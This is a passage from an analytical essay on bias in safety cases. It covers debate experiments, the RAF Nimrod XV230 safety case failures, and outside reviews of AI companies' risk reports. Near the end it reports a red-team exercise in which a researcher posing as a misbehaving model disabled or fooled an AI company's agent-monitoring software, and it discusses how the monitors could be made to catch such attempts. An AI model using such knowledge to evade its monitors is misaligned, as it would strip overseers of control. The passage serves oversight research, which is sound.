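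In another version, also with 200 lawyers, anyone who correctly guessed whether the man had stolen the secrets could enter a lottery for $200. The assigned side still affected the character ratings, though less (the two groups of lawyers differed by 0.9 points, compared with about 1.5). Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and that people can't control it. The lottery only weakly supports this, because it rewarded the guess about the theft, not the character ratings, which couldn't be marked right or wrong. The researchers also report effects on beliefs about guilt and punishment, which matter more for safety cases because an engineer can become fond of a pump without misjudging its battery.

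The bias can also appear quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students assigned a side in a classroom exercise substantially overestimated its chances within 40 minutes. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that predicting calls for more neutrality than arguing.

Schwardmann and colleagues studied this question by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The organisers announced a motion, assigned each team a side at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters answered questions about relevant facts. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning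 a cash prize.

The two sides had given almost identical answers at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought facts that suited its own case were more likely to be true than the other side did, by 7 percentage points. The debaters also predicted whether their side of the motion would win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result, and the two sides' predictions differed by 6 points. Before the debate, their side made no significant difference to how they divided money between charities.

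These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation for the facts and the predictions. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have published the more striking laboratory results and designed their experiments to leave a lot of room for self-persuasion. The figure from the debates is probably a better guide to what happens outside a laboratory, but the debaters had only 15 minutes and didn't expect to defend the same side the next day. Someone writing a safety case may defend one conclusion for years.

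Raising the prize from 5 euros to 50 did not reduce the gap over facts. It may have reduced the gap in predictions, but the data were too noisy to tell. Debaters with more years of experience showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much in their predictions. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce the bias either, though the debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. Most of the bias about facts remained on the second day of the competition.

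Judges gave higher scores to debaters who already agreed with their assigned side. This gives a company a reason to prefer a sincere author. A regulator may more readily trust someone who believes the pump is safe, and the company doesn't need to ask anyone to lie.

### How the belief changes

The experiments also suggest how people come to believe what they are arguing. Before the debates, 57% of the arguments debaters could think of supported their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to this imbalance, because people search harder for arguments on one side and then don't correct for it. In the lawsuit, Hippel and Hoeppner found that the way people weighed the legal arguments explained the whole effect of knowing their role early. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

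This is close to what Leveson worries about. The debaters looked for arguments much as Author A looked for tests, except that the chance to win determined which arguments they looked for.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested the explanation by having some students first list the weaknesses in their own case. They used the motorcycle lawsuit again, with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Without the listing task, the motorcyclists' guesses about the judge's award exceeded the drivers' by about $21,800 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was only about $4,700, and 4% of pairs failed to settle.

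Students who were only pretending to have a strong case would already have known its weaknesses, so listing them should not have changed their guesses. But students also read in the instructions that people in their position are often surprised by a ruling worse than they expected, and some may have adjusted their guesses because of that warning. However, Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier research that telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. The listing therefore seems to have mattered, although an experiment that asked for the list without the warning would settle the question.

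### A mixed account

If these experiments apply to safety cases, a reward can slant a document without anyone deciding to slant it. The author stands to gain from approval and so wants to conclude that the pump is safe. The author looks harder for reasons to accept that conclusion than to doubt it, reads ambiguous results generously, and ends up believing the case. This account combines incentives with cognitive bias, because the reward determines which conclusion the biased reasoning favors.

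*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a similar effect in accountants, called "moral seduction", to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

This has a limit because, as Kunda points out, people need a justification that seems reasonable. Author C found excuses for three failures, but if the pump had failed all ten tests, or had given a volunteer an overdose in front of witnesses, it is hard to see what excuse C could have found. Author B, who doesn't need to believe the case, could have left those results out too.

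The mixed account therefore predicts that sincere slant should be worst where the evidence is ambiguous and should shrink as the evidence becomes clearer. The purely strategic account doesn't predict this. The experiments do little to test the prediction, because most of them deliberately used ambiguous material. Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules, and the debate organisers chose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. But many claims in safety cases are ambiguous too. An engineer estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened can choose from a wide range of defensible figures, and can sincerely settle on a low one.

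The mixed account doesn't explain all slanted reporting, such as the readings that pollution auditors in Gujarat apparently made up. Some authors mislead knowingly, and a theory of self-deception shouldn't be used to excuse them.

The incentive account's main claim, that rewards cause one-sided safety cases, still stands. The mixed account accepts this claim but rejects the further assumption that the author knows the rewards are having this effect. The experiments also make it more plausible that the prospect of approval leads a developer's managers to underestimate the risk of an accident.

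The framing account still describes how an honest person comes to write a slanted document. The flat-fee agents and the lawyers who only imagined having a client provide some support for its claim that a stake isn't needed, but even they had somebody's interests to serve. Wason's students had no side and searched too narrowly for a rule, but nobody has shown that simply telling an engineer to support a safety claim would change what the engineer believes about a pump. Most of the lawyers and debaters wanted to win, so not all of the evidence on them supports the framing account.

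### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on safety cases that varies the claim and the reward separately. Such an experiment would need six groups of engineers, all with the same simulated pump, tools and number of hours. The experimenters would plant faults in the pump so that they knew the right answer.

The experimenters would assign a third of the engineers to argue that the pump is safe, a third to argue that it is unsafe, and a third to assess how safe it is. Half of each group would earn a bonus if a panel of reviewers approved the pump, and the other half would earn one if the risk they stated in their document was close to the true risk. The experimenters would count the faults each engineer found and the faults each document reported. After the engineers handed in their documents, the experimenters would ask them for private estimates of the risk and pay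 them for accuracy.

The same design would work for an AI model. Barrett and colleagues use the top-level claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One group could argue for that claim, another could argue that deployment does pose unacceptable cyber risk, and a third could estimate the risk.

The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Effect of arguing "safe" rather than assessing | Effect of pay for approval rather than accuracy | Private estimates of the risk |
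|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Engineers find fewer faults, whatever the pay | None | Too low after arguing "safe", whatever the pay |
| Incentive, with purely strategic authors | None | Engineers report fewer faults | No bias in any group |
| Mixed | Little, if pay rewards accuracy | Engineers report fewer faults and explain away more of those they find | Too low where pay rewards approval |

Strategic and self-deceived authors would both report fewer faults when paid for approval, so the private estimates are needed to tell them apart. An engineer who suspected the battery was faulty and avoided testing it would also find fewer faults, but would still reveal the suspicion in a private estimate when paid for accuracy.

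The most informative group might be the engineers who have to argue that the pump is unsafe but earn a bonus if the panel approves it. They are like a company's internal critics who own shares in it. If the framing account is right, they would search for danger as thoroughly as engineers paid for accuracy. If the incentive account is right, they would write a weak attack and know it was weak. If the mixed account is right, the attack would also be weak, but they would sincerely think they had tried.

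The experimenters could also use the same timing as the lawsuit experiment. They would give some engineers a finished set of test results to write up, including the failures, and announce the bonus for approval either before or after the engineers read the results. Since these engineers would not choose which tests to run, a difference in private estimates between the two groups would have to come from how they interpreted the results.

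Given the experiments on roles, a mixed result is most likely. Pay would very probably affect the documents and would probably affect private beliefs somewhat. It is much harder to predict whether engineers paid for accuracy would still find fewer faults because they had been told to argue that the pump was safe. That question matters most for Leveson's argument, and no existing experiment comes close to testing it.

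The experiment would also need a lot of engineers. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. If the effect were as large as the average in the laboratory experiments, about 0.87, each of the six groups would need 21 people, or fewer than 130 in all. If it were closer to the quarter of a standard deviation found among the debaters, each group would need 256 people, or more than 1,500 in all. Researchers could recruit that many students for an afternoon on a simulated pump, but they would struggle to recruit that many practising safety engineers, and few companies would lend them for the weeks that a real safety case takes.

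## The Nimrod safety case under both explanations

Without an experiment, people who disagree about safety cases have to argue from accidents, and they often use the same one, the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230. The maritime reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, its manufacturer and Britain's Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

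Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the accident for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Of these, complacency is closest to the framing account and cynicism to the incentive account, while incompetence fits neither.

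### From the hazard list to the sign-off

A duct carried hot air from one of the Nimrod's engines to another, so the crew could shut down an engine in flight and restart it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers notes in its summary of the review that the duct ran close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions: the original duct in about 1969, a cooling system added in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. He thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay and ignited on the duct. The crew could not reach that bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

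Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's had already begun in 2001, and it went through these steps:

1. The ministry hired BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, to list and assess the hazards. The company charged several hundred thousand pounds, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers.
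2. BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the hot duct as Hazard H73 but did not properly assess it. The company left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both.
3. BAE Systems presented its work at meetings in 2004 to the ministry's Nimrod team and to QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser. They signed it off, during what Haddon-Cave described in the speech as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.
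4. The ministry's team graded the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

George Baber, who led that team, later told the coroner's inquest that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported.

Haddon-Cave's own review attributes the last phase of the safety case to the ministry's team, so his statement in the speech that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely is not quite right. BAE Systems failed to assess the fatal hazard, but the ministry decided that the hazard was tolerable. An explanation of the Nimrod case therefore has to cover the ministry's behaviour as well as BAE Systems'.

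### "Safe anyway"

The best evidence for the framing account is what Haddon-Cave called a "general malaise". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe has little reason to follow up a hazard still listed as open.

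Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Suppose a flaw in the fleet would cause a fatal fire about once in every 60 years of service. The chance of getting through 30 years without one would be

e^(−30/60) ≈ 0.61.

An engineer who started out 50% confident that the fleet had no such flaw would be only 62% confident after those 30 years (1/1.61). The Nimrod had also changed since 1969. By 2004, it had carried permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, for only about 15 years. A flaw that depended on this equipment would have had a 78% chance of causing no fatal fire in that time, so the engineer's confidence that there was no such flaw should have risen only from 50% to 56%.

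The record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one, and the RAF had been flying the ageing aircraft more intensively since the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what this meant for the fleet or its safety case.

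All this looks like confirmation bias, but it isn't clear that being told to show the aircraft was safe caused it. Leveson argues that such an instruction distorts the search for evidence. But the Nimrod's engineers and managers seem to have got their confidence from the aircraft's long service, which began decades before anyone asked for a safety case. They might have been just as complacent if the ministry had asked them for a neutral estimate of the risk.

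Haddon-Cave did partly blame the claim itself. In the 2017 speech he repeated a dozen shortcomings his review had found in military safety cases generally. One was that they argued an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so tended to become "self-fulfilling prophesies". He wanted the ministry to call them "Risk Cases" for this reason. His view is close to Leveson's, and he had spent far longer than most critics examining a real example. But he was criticizing military safety cases in general, and his finding about the Nimrod in particular was that people assumed it was safe.

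The hazard list fits awkwardly with the framing account. Author A never thought of testing the insulin pump with a failing battery, but BAE Systems had identified the hot duct and listed it as H73, so whatever went wrong happened after the search. A defender of the framing account can answer that confirmation bias also affects how people interpret what they find, which would fit the ministry's lenient grading. The safety case also had at least one plain omission, the lack of fire suppression in the bay.

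### What BAE Systems told its customer

The evidence for the incentive account is stronger at the handover. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task. He also found that the company "deliberately did not disclose" to the ministry how many hazards still needed assessment. For many of these, it had only vaguely recommended further work. He thought these findings raised questions about the company's ethical culture.

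Sincere bias can't explain deliberate non-disclosure, because people who had convinced themselves that the work was complete would have had nothing to hide. BAE Systems also stood to gain, since it was being paid for a finished safety case. It may also have wanted to avoid a thorough assessment of the duct, which would have exposed a flaw that its predecessors had designed, though Haddon-Cave's summary does not allege this motive.

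The company, though, mainly concealed that the work was unfinished. Author B ran all ten tests on the pump and hid three failures. BAE Systems was more like an author who runs seven tests, writes "further work required" beside the other three and lets the customer believe the job is done. Such an author may not know that the product is dangerous. BAE Systems was also rewarded for completing the job, and completing it honestly would have earned the same fee but cost more.

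The customer could probably have discovered the truth by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry's team for failing to do so, and QinetiQ for signing off the work without having read any of the reports. In the economists' models of disclosure, a sceptical decision-maker punishes a developer for withholding results, but nobody at these meetings was sceptical enough to ask how many hazards were still open.

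The ministry had its own reasons to want a reassuring answer. The Nimrod's replacement was late, so the aircraft had to keep flying past its planned retirement, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased demand for it. In Haddon-Cave's view, military safety cases tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants". The ministry, which received the Nimrod safety case, had much the same interest in its conclusion as the organisation that wrote it.

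### How the companies and the ministry responded

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted "a number of failings" in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. It did not mention the finding that it had deliberately kept information from its customer, a more serious charge than failing to follow procedures.

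Two weeks later the company's chairman, Dick Olver, took questions after a lecture on ethical leadership. According to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), he pointed out that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE Systems officials and said he would not be blown off course. The campaign group is hostile to the company and its members were protesting outside, so its account may be ungenerous. Nineteen interviews are a weak basis for judging the culture of a company with some 105,000 employees, but they may be plenty for establishing what a few managers told a customer in 2004.

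QinetiQ said that it needed time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes (Ministry of Defence, 2009, *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*). By December the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave welcomed this in a short public statement (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

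### Haste, old paper and a shrinking budget

Much of what Haddon-Cave found had little to do with either bias or reward. BAE Systems had planned the work poorly and rushed it, and its reports were full of factual and analytical errors. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical handover meeting without briefing them adequately.

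The people who knew the aircraft best did not help draw up its safety case. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had taken part, and that very few knew the safety case existed. He also complained that safety cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological" exercises, in which consultants searched decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as its designers had intended it. An author who works this way will miss leaks and worn parts even if they have no preferred conclusion.

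The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut its costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006 while repeatedly reorganising. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Baber said his superiors sometimes failed to supervise him, and he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of safety oversight above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained why Baber gave the safety case too little attention, but did not excuse it.

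Those incentives rewarded saving money, and an official can save money on a safety case by neglecting it, whatever its conclusion. The incentive account is about rewards for approval, so it would be a stretch to count every budget cut as support for it.

One episode in the chapter looks more like motivated reasoning. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. In the notes of a meeting about the team's report, these concerns are dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Like Author C, the people at that meeting knew of the adverse evidence and had a reason for discounting it. The notes don't show whether they believed that reason. They discounted the evidence three years before work on the safety case began, so they didn't need a safety case to do it.

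Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, with some hazards rated too high and others too low. Here the result was one-sided, partly because the Nimrod was already flying. An unfinished safety case would have kept a new system out of service if its developer had to justify it before use, but it left the Nimrod in service with its hazards still open. Careless work therefore had the same effect as biased work, even if nobody favoured the conclusion.

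### A bad method or a bad example

Leveson cites the Nimrod accident as evidence against safety cases in general. In her slides on certification, she wrote that the investigators "placed primary responsibility for accident on use of safety cases". This overstates what Haddon-Cave found. In his speech, he listed seven steps that led to the loss, beginning with poor design in the 1960s, and the safety case was the sixth. In his review, he blamed the organisations and people who produced the safety case for its failure. Leveson's wording is fairer in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, where she called safety cases "a major contributor to the accident".

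Haddon-Cave partly shared her view. He said in the speech that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. If the Nimrod's safety case made people less alert, it did harm beyond failing to find the fault, and this could help explain why the ruptured duct on XV227 caused so little concern. But he believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The hot duct had been in the aircraft since about 1969, and whatever checks the RAF relied on in the three decades before it required safety cases had not removed the danger either.

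Wilkinson replied that the Nimrod case was "a seriously flawed safety case model" and that Leveson had relied on it too heavily. This defence risks being circular, because if every safety case that fails counts as a flawed example, no failure can count against the method.

Wilkinson can avoid the problem by pointing to differences that were visible before the crash. In the offshore regime he helped to develop, the company that runs a platform is responsible for its safety case, and an outside regulator challenges it. The Nimrod's manufacturer did most of the work on the safety case but didn't operate the aircraft, the operators took no part, and the ministry was customer, operator and judge of the result. Given these differences, a critic of offshore safety cases would need evidence from the offshore industry.

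However, the faults in the Nimrod safety case were not unusual. Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for North Sea oil, heard similar complaints when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. Britain's railways had these problems even though their regulator was separate from the operating companies.

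This makes the Nimrod safety case harder to dismiss as an exception, but it doesn't show that Leveson's explanation is right. The railway witnesses complained about consultants, bureaucracy and shallow audits. Those are faults in how people use safety cases, and a list of prescribed checks could have all of them. Only one of Haddon-Cave's dozen complaints, the one about self-fulfilling prophecies, is clearly about arguing for safety.

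Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and recommended that the ministry keep them, which it did. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* uses the Nimrod safety case as an example of what to avoid, but still defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe for a given application". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, includes an appendix on the Nimrod safety case's shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors. In practice, British regulators have sided with Wilkinson. This shows how they read the review, but they had been using safety cases for years and had not tested them against an alternative.

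### Judging one case after the crash

Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because the aircraft had exploded. Nobody held a similar inquiry into the safety cases of aircraft that kept flying. If he was right that military safety cases generally had these faults, many safe aircraft must have had bad safety cases too. Suppose 90% of military safety cases were overlong, written by outsiders and biased towards concluding that the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod's safety case would then probably have had those faults whether or not they contributed to the crash.

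Hindsight makes some of the findings less reliable than others. A thread on a pilots' forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, reproduces a news report in which Baber told the inquest that they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now. H73 was one entry in a long list, and it is easy to call it obvious after people have died. But anyone could have counted the hazards in 2004 and seen that 40% were open.

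The same distinction applies to doubts about the fire. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, and BAE Systems said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". British and American specialists supported the main conclusions about the cause. But even if they were wrong and the fire started elsewhere, BAE Systems still handed over an unfinished safety case and the ministry still accepted it.

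The government had also asked Haddon-Cave to decide who was responsible. He criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run defence logistics. An inquiry with that task tends to describe an accident in terms of people's failings. He tried to allow for this and, according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, judged people by the standards expected of them at the time. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the inquiry had no statutory powers, was based in ministry premises and used some ministry staff, but thinks its conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

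The findings also do not show which cause mattered more, because complacency may have made the concealment easier. A manager at BAE Systems who sincerely thought the Nimrod was safe could have regarded the open hazards as unfinished paperwork, and seen little harm in letting the customer think the paperwork was complete. The same manager might have spoken up if he or she had believed that one of those hazards could bring down an aircraft. Haddon-Cave's finding that the company deliberately withheld the figures concerns what the managers knew about the document, and leaves open whether they believed the aircraft was safe.

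## Whether opposed review corrects a one-sided case

QinetiQ was supposed to check the Nimrod safety case but signed it off without reading the reports, so the accident is poor evidence of what a determined reviewer can achieve. Better evidence comes from mock trials, experiments with AI models, an assessment of a missile defence system and outside reviews of AI companies' reports, though none of these is a controlled trial of safety case review.

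A reviewer can reread the evidence in the document, get evidence the author left out, or run a new test. These methods find different authors' omissions. In the laboratory's records, a reviewer would find the failures that Authors B and C left out of the insulin pump's safety case, but only a new test would reveal what Author A never thought of and Author D avoided.

### Opposed lawyers in mock trials

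In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether hearing from opposed lawyers reduces the effect of a judge's existing bias. They led some of the people playing the judge to expect that a defendant had acted unlawfully. The judges then heard the case from either two opposed lawyers or a single neutral presenter. The expectation influenced their verdicts less when they heard from two lawyers.

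The lawyers added no new facts, so the improvement must have come from how they presented the ones they had. This is encouraging for anyone who shares Leveson's worry that regulators slip into the mindset of the people who wrote the safety case. But the experimenters had created the bias before the hearing began, whereas Leveson thinks the developer's argument creates it. A regulator usually reads that argument first and may not hear from a critic until much later.

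In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had law students play investigating lawyers and pay for each fact they uncovered. Students who represented one side searched harder than neutral investigators only when the early facts went against their client. Opposed lawyers therefore brought out more evidence, but most of the extra favoured the weaker side, so the judge got a more even picture than the facts justified.

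A made-up example shows how large such a distortion could be. Suppose 75% of the discoverable facts about a pump count in its favour, and each side reports only the facts that help it. If both sides check 20 facts, the developer reports 15 good ones and the critic reports 5 bad ones, so the regulator hears the true proportion. If the critic is losing and checks 40 while the developer still checks 20, the regulator hears 15 good facts and 10 bad ones, and the good share drops to 60%. If the pump were dangerous, the developer would search harder, and the pump would look safer than it is.

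This matters more for claims that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, such as a claim that staff would notice an AI model misbehaving, than for claims that one confirmed overdose can settle.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues studied a situation closer to Author B's. One party knew a damaging fact and had a reason to hide it. The fact came out more often under an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge controls the questioning, if the other party knew nothing about it, but an adversarial procedure worked better if the other party had a clue to it.

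For safety cases, this suggests that appointing an opponent helps little unless the opponent has some idea of what to ask for. An engineer who has seen other pumps fail on a low battery already has some idea, but a newcomer may need to browse the laboratory's records to get one.

The experimenters in these studies wrote the facts in advance. Lawyers could uncover facts, but nobody had to invent a test, and the cases lasted hours rather than months. The experiments are therefore more informative about hidden or badly interpreted evidence than about Author A's problem.

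### Two AI models and a weaker judge

AI researchers have run similar experiments to help people supervise models that have more knowledge than they do. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, right or wrong. A regulator who reads a safety case without hearing from an opponent is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

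The first experiments used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

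Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters chose at random which answer the consultant would defend. But judges did better with debate than on their own in only some tasks, most clearly those where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

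That pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from revealing omitted evidence. If one model leaves out a passage that weakens its case, its opponent can quote it. When the judge has already seen everything, the debaters can only offer different readings of the same material, which helps less reliably.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited judges who already held strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after hearing from either two opposed models (debate) or only one (consultancy). Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall compared with consultancy, with gains of about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics. The sceptics most needed correcting but gained least, which suggests that opposed review may also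 do less for a regulator who is already convinced that a system is safe.

Consultancy also puts the single advocate on the wrong side about half the time, while most developers who submit a safety case may well be right. Suppose the judges in the 2023 experiment had agreed with 90% of the advocates who were right and rejected 58% of those who were wrong, which averages out at 74%. If only one developer in ten made a false safety claim, judges like these would be right about 87% of the time

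(0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.58 ≈ 0.87),

which is better than the 84% for debate. But they would still accept 42% of the false claims. If judges did equally well in a debate whichever side was right, they would accept only 16% of them. So debate could prevent many dangerous approvals without improving overall accuracy, at the price of rejecting more safe systems.

The debaters in these experiments had equal access to the evidence, every question had a known answer, and a genuine quotation could often settle the matter. A critic of a safety case rarely has as much information as the developer, and there may be no passage to quote because nobody ran the relevant test.

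### Scenarios for an accidental launch

The missile defence assessment by Leveson's group, which delayed deployment by six months, is the clearest engineering example of a reviewer looking for dangers nobody had found. The group did not have to rebut a developer's argument.

Some of the launch scenarios that the group found came from cases the software didn't cover, and others came from obscure timing problems. According to Leveson, fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found these scenarios. If the developer's analysis relied on those techniques, rereading it would have been little use. The group did something closer to running a new test, although it worked by analysis and didn't need to launch anything.

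The group's new technique probably accounts for part of the result on missile defence, because it can evidently find extra hazards even when nobody is checking up on a developer. Leveson's slides describe a joint project with JAXA, Japan's space agency, in which her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the technique with fault trees on an unmanned cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. Both methods identified component failures, but the new one also identified causes that the fault trees had missed. The evidence on both systems comes from Leveson, who invented the technique.

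The setting resembles safety case review in the ways that matter most, because the system was real, dangerous and close to deployment, and somebody had the authority to stop it. Nobody has that authority in the mock trials, the AI debates or most outside reviews of AI companies. However, the example lacks a comparison, since nobody asked a second group to use the same technique to try to show that the system was safe.

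### What METR found by rereading

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to a series of safety case reviews by the same outsider, but they aren't opposed review in the strict sense. Barrett and colleagues want challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, whereas METR sets out to judge whether the company's conclusion is right and has usually agreed with it.

METR's access has varied considerably. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. For the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the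 company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR made most of its findings in the early reviews by rereading. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much. It also noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a survey that small, and this error favoured the company's conclusion. A single error like this isn't enough to tell whether the cause was bias or carelessness.

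METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had known only what was in the report. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Rereading the report exposed the weak argument, but METR needed other evidence to decide whether the conclusion was true.

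In the same review, METR also found an omission in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had considered the danger of models fully automating research, but not that AI could speed up research substantially well before then. METR repeated the point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. So a reader with different ideas can sometimes notice a missing hazard from the document alone.

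Anthropic promised to revise the report, a result many reviewers don't get. But METR published its review in May, about three months after Anthropic released the model.

### A test of Anthropic's monitoring

METR has also run new tests. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of the assessment, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

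METR (2026) reported in its June progress report that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a model would probably have had to plan the attack in writing, and METR thought the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also watched the researcher's notes. It concluded that current models would find the attack very hard.

A reviewer could not have established this by rereading a safety case. If a company wrote only that monitoring software watched its agents, a reviewer could doubt that the software worked but would have nothing definite to report. After the test, the company knew of a specific weakness it could fix, and METR had reason to think that the weakness was not yet dangerous.

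### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's review of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, is a better example of finding what an author left out. In the public version, the company wrote that its researchers were working considerably faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

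The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

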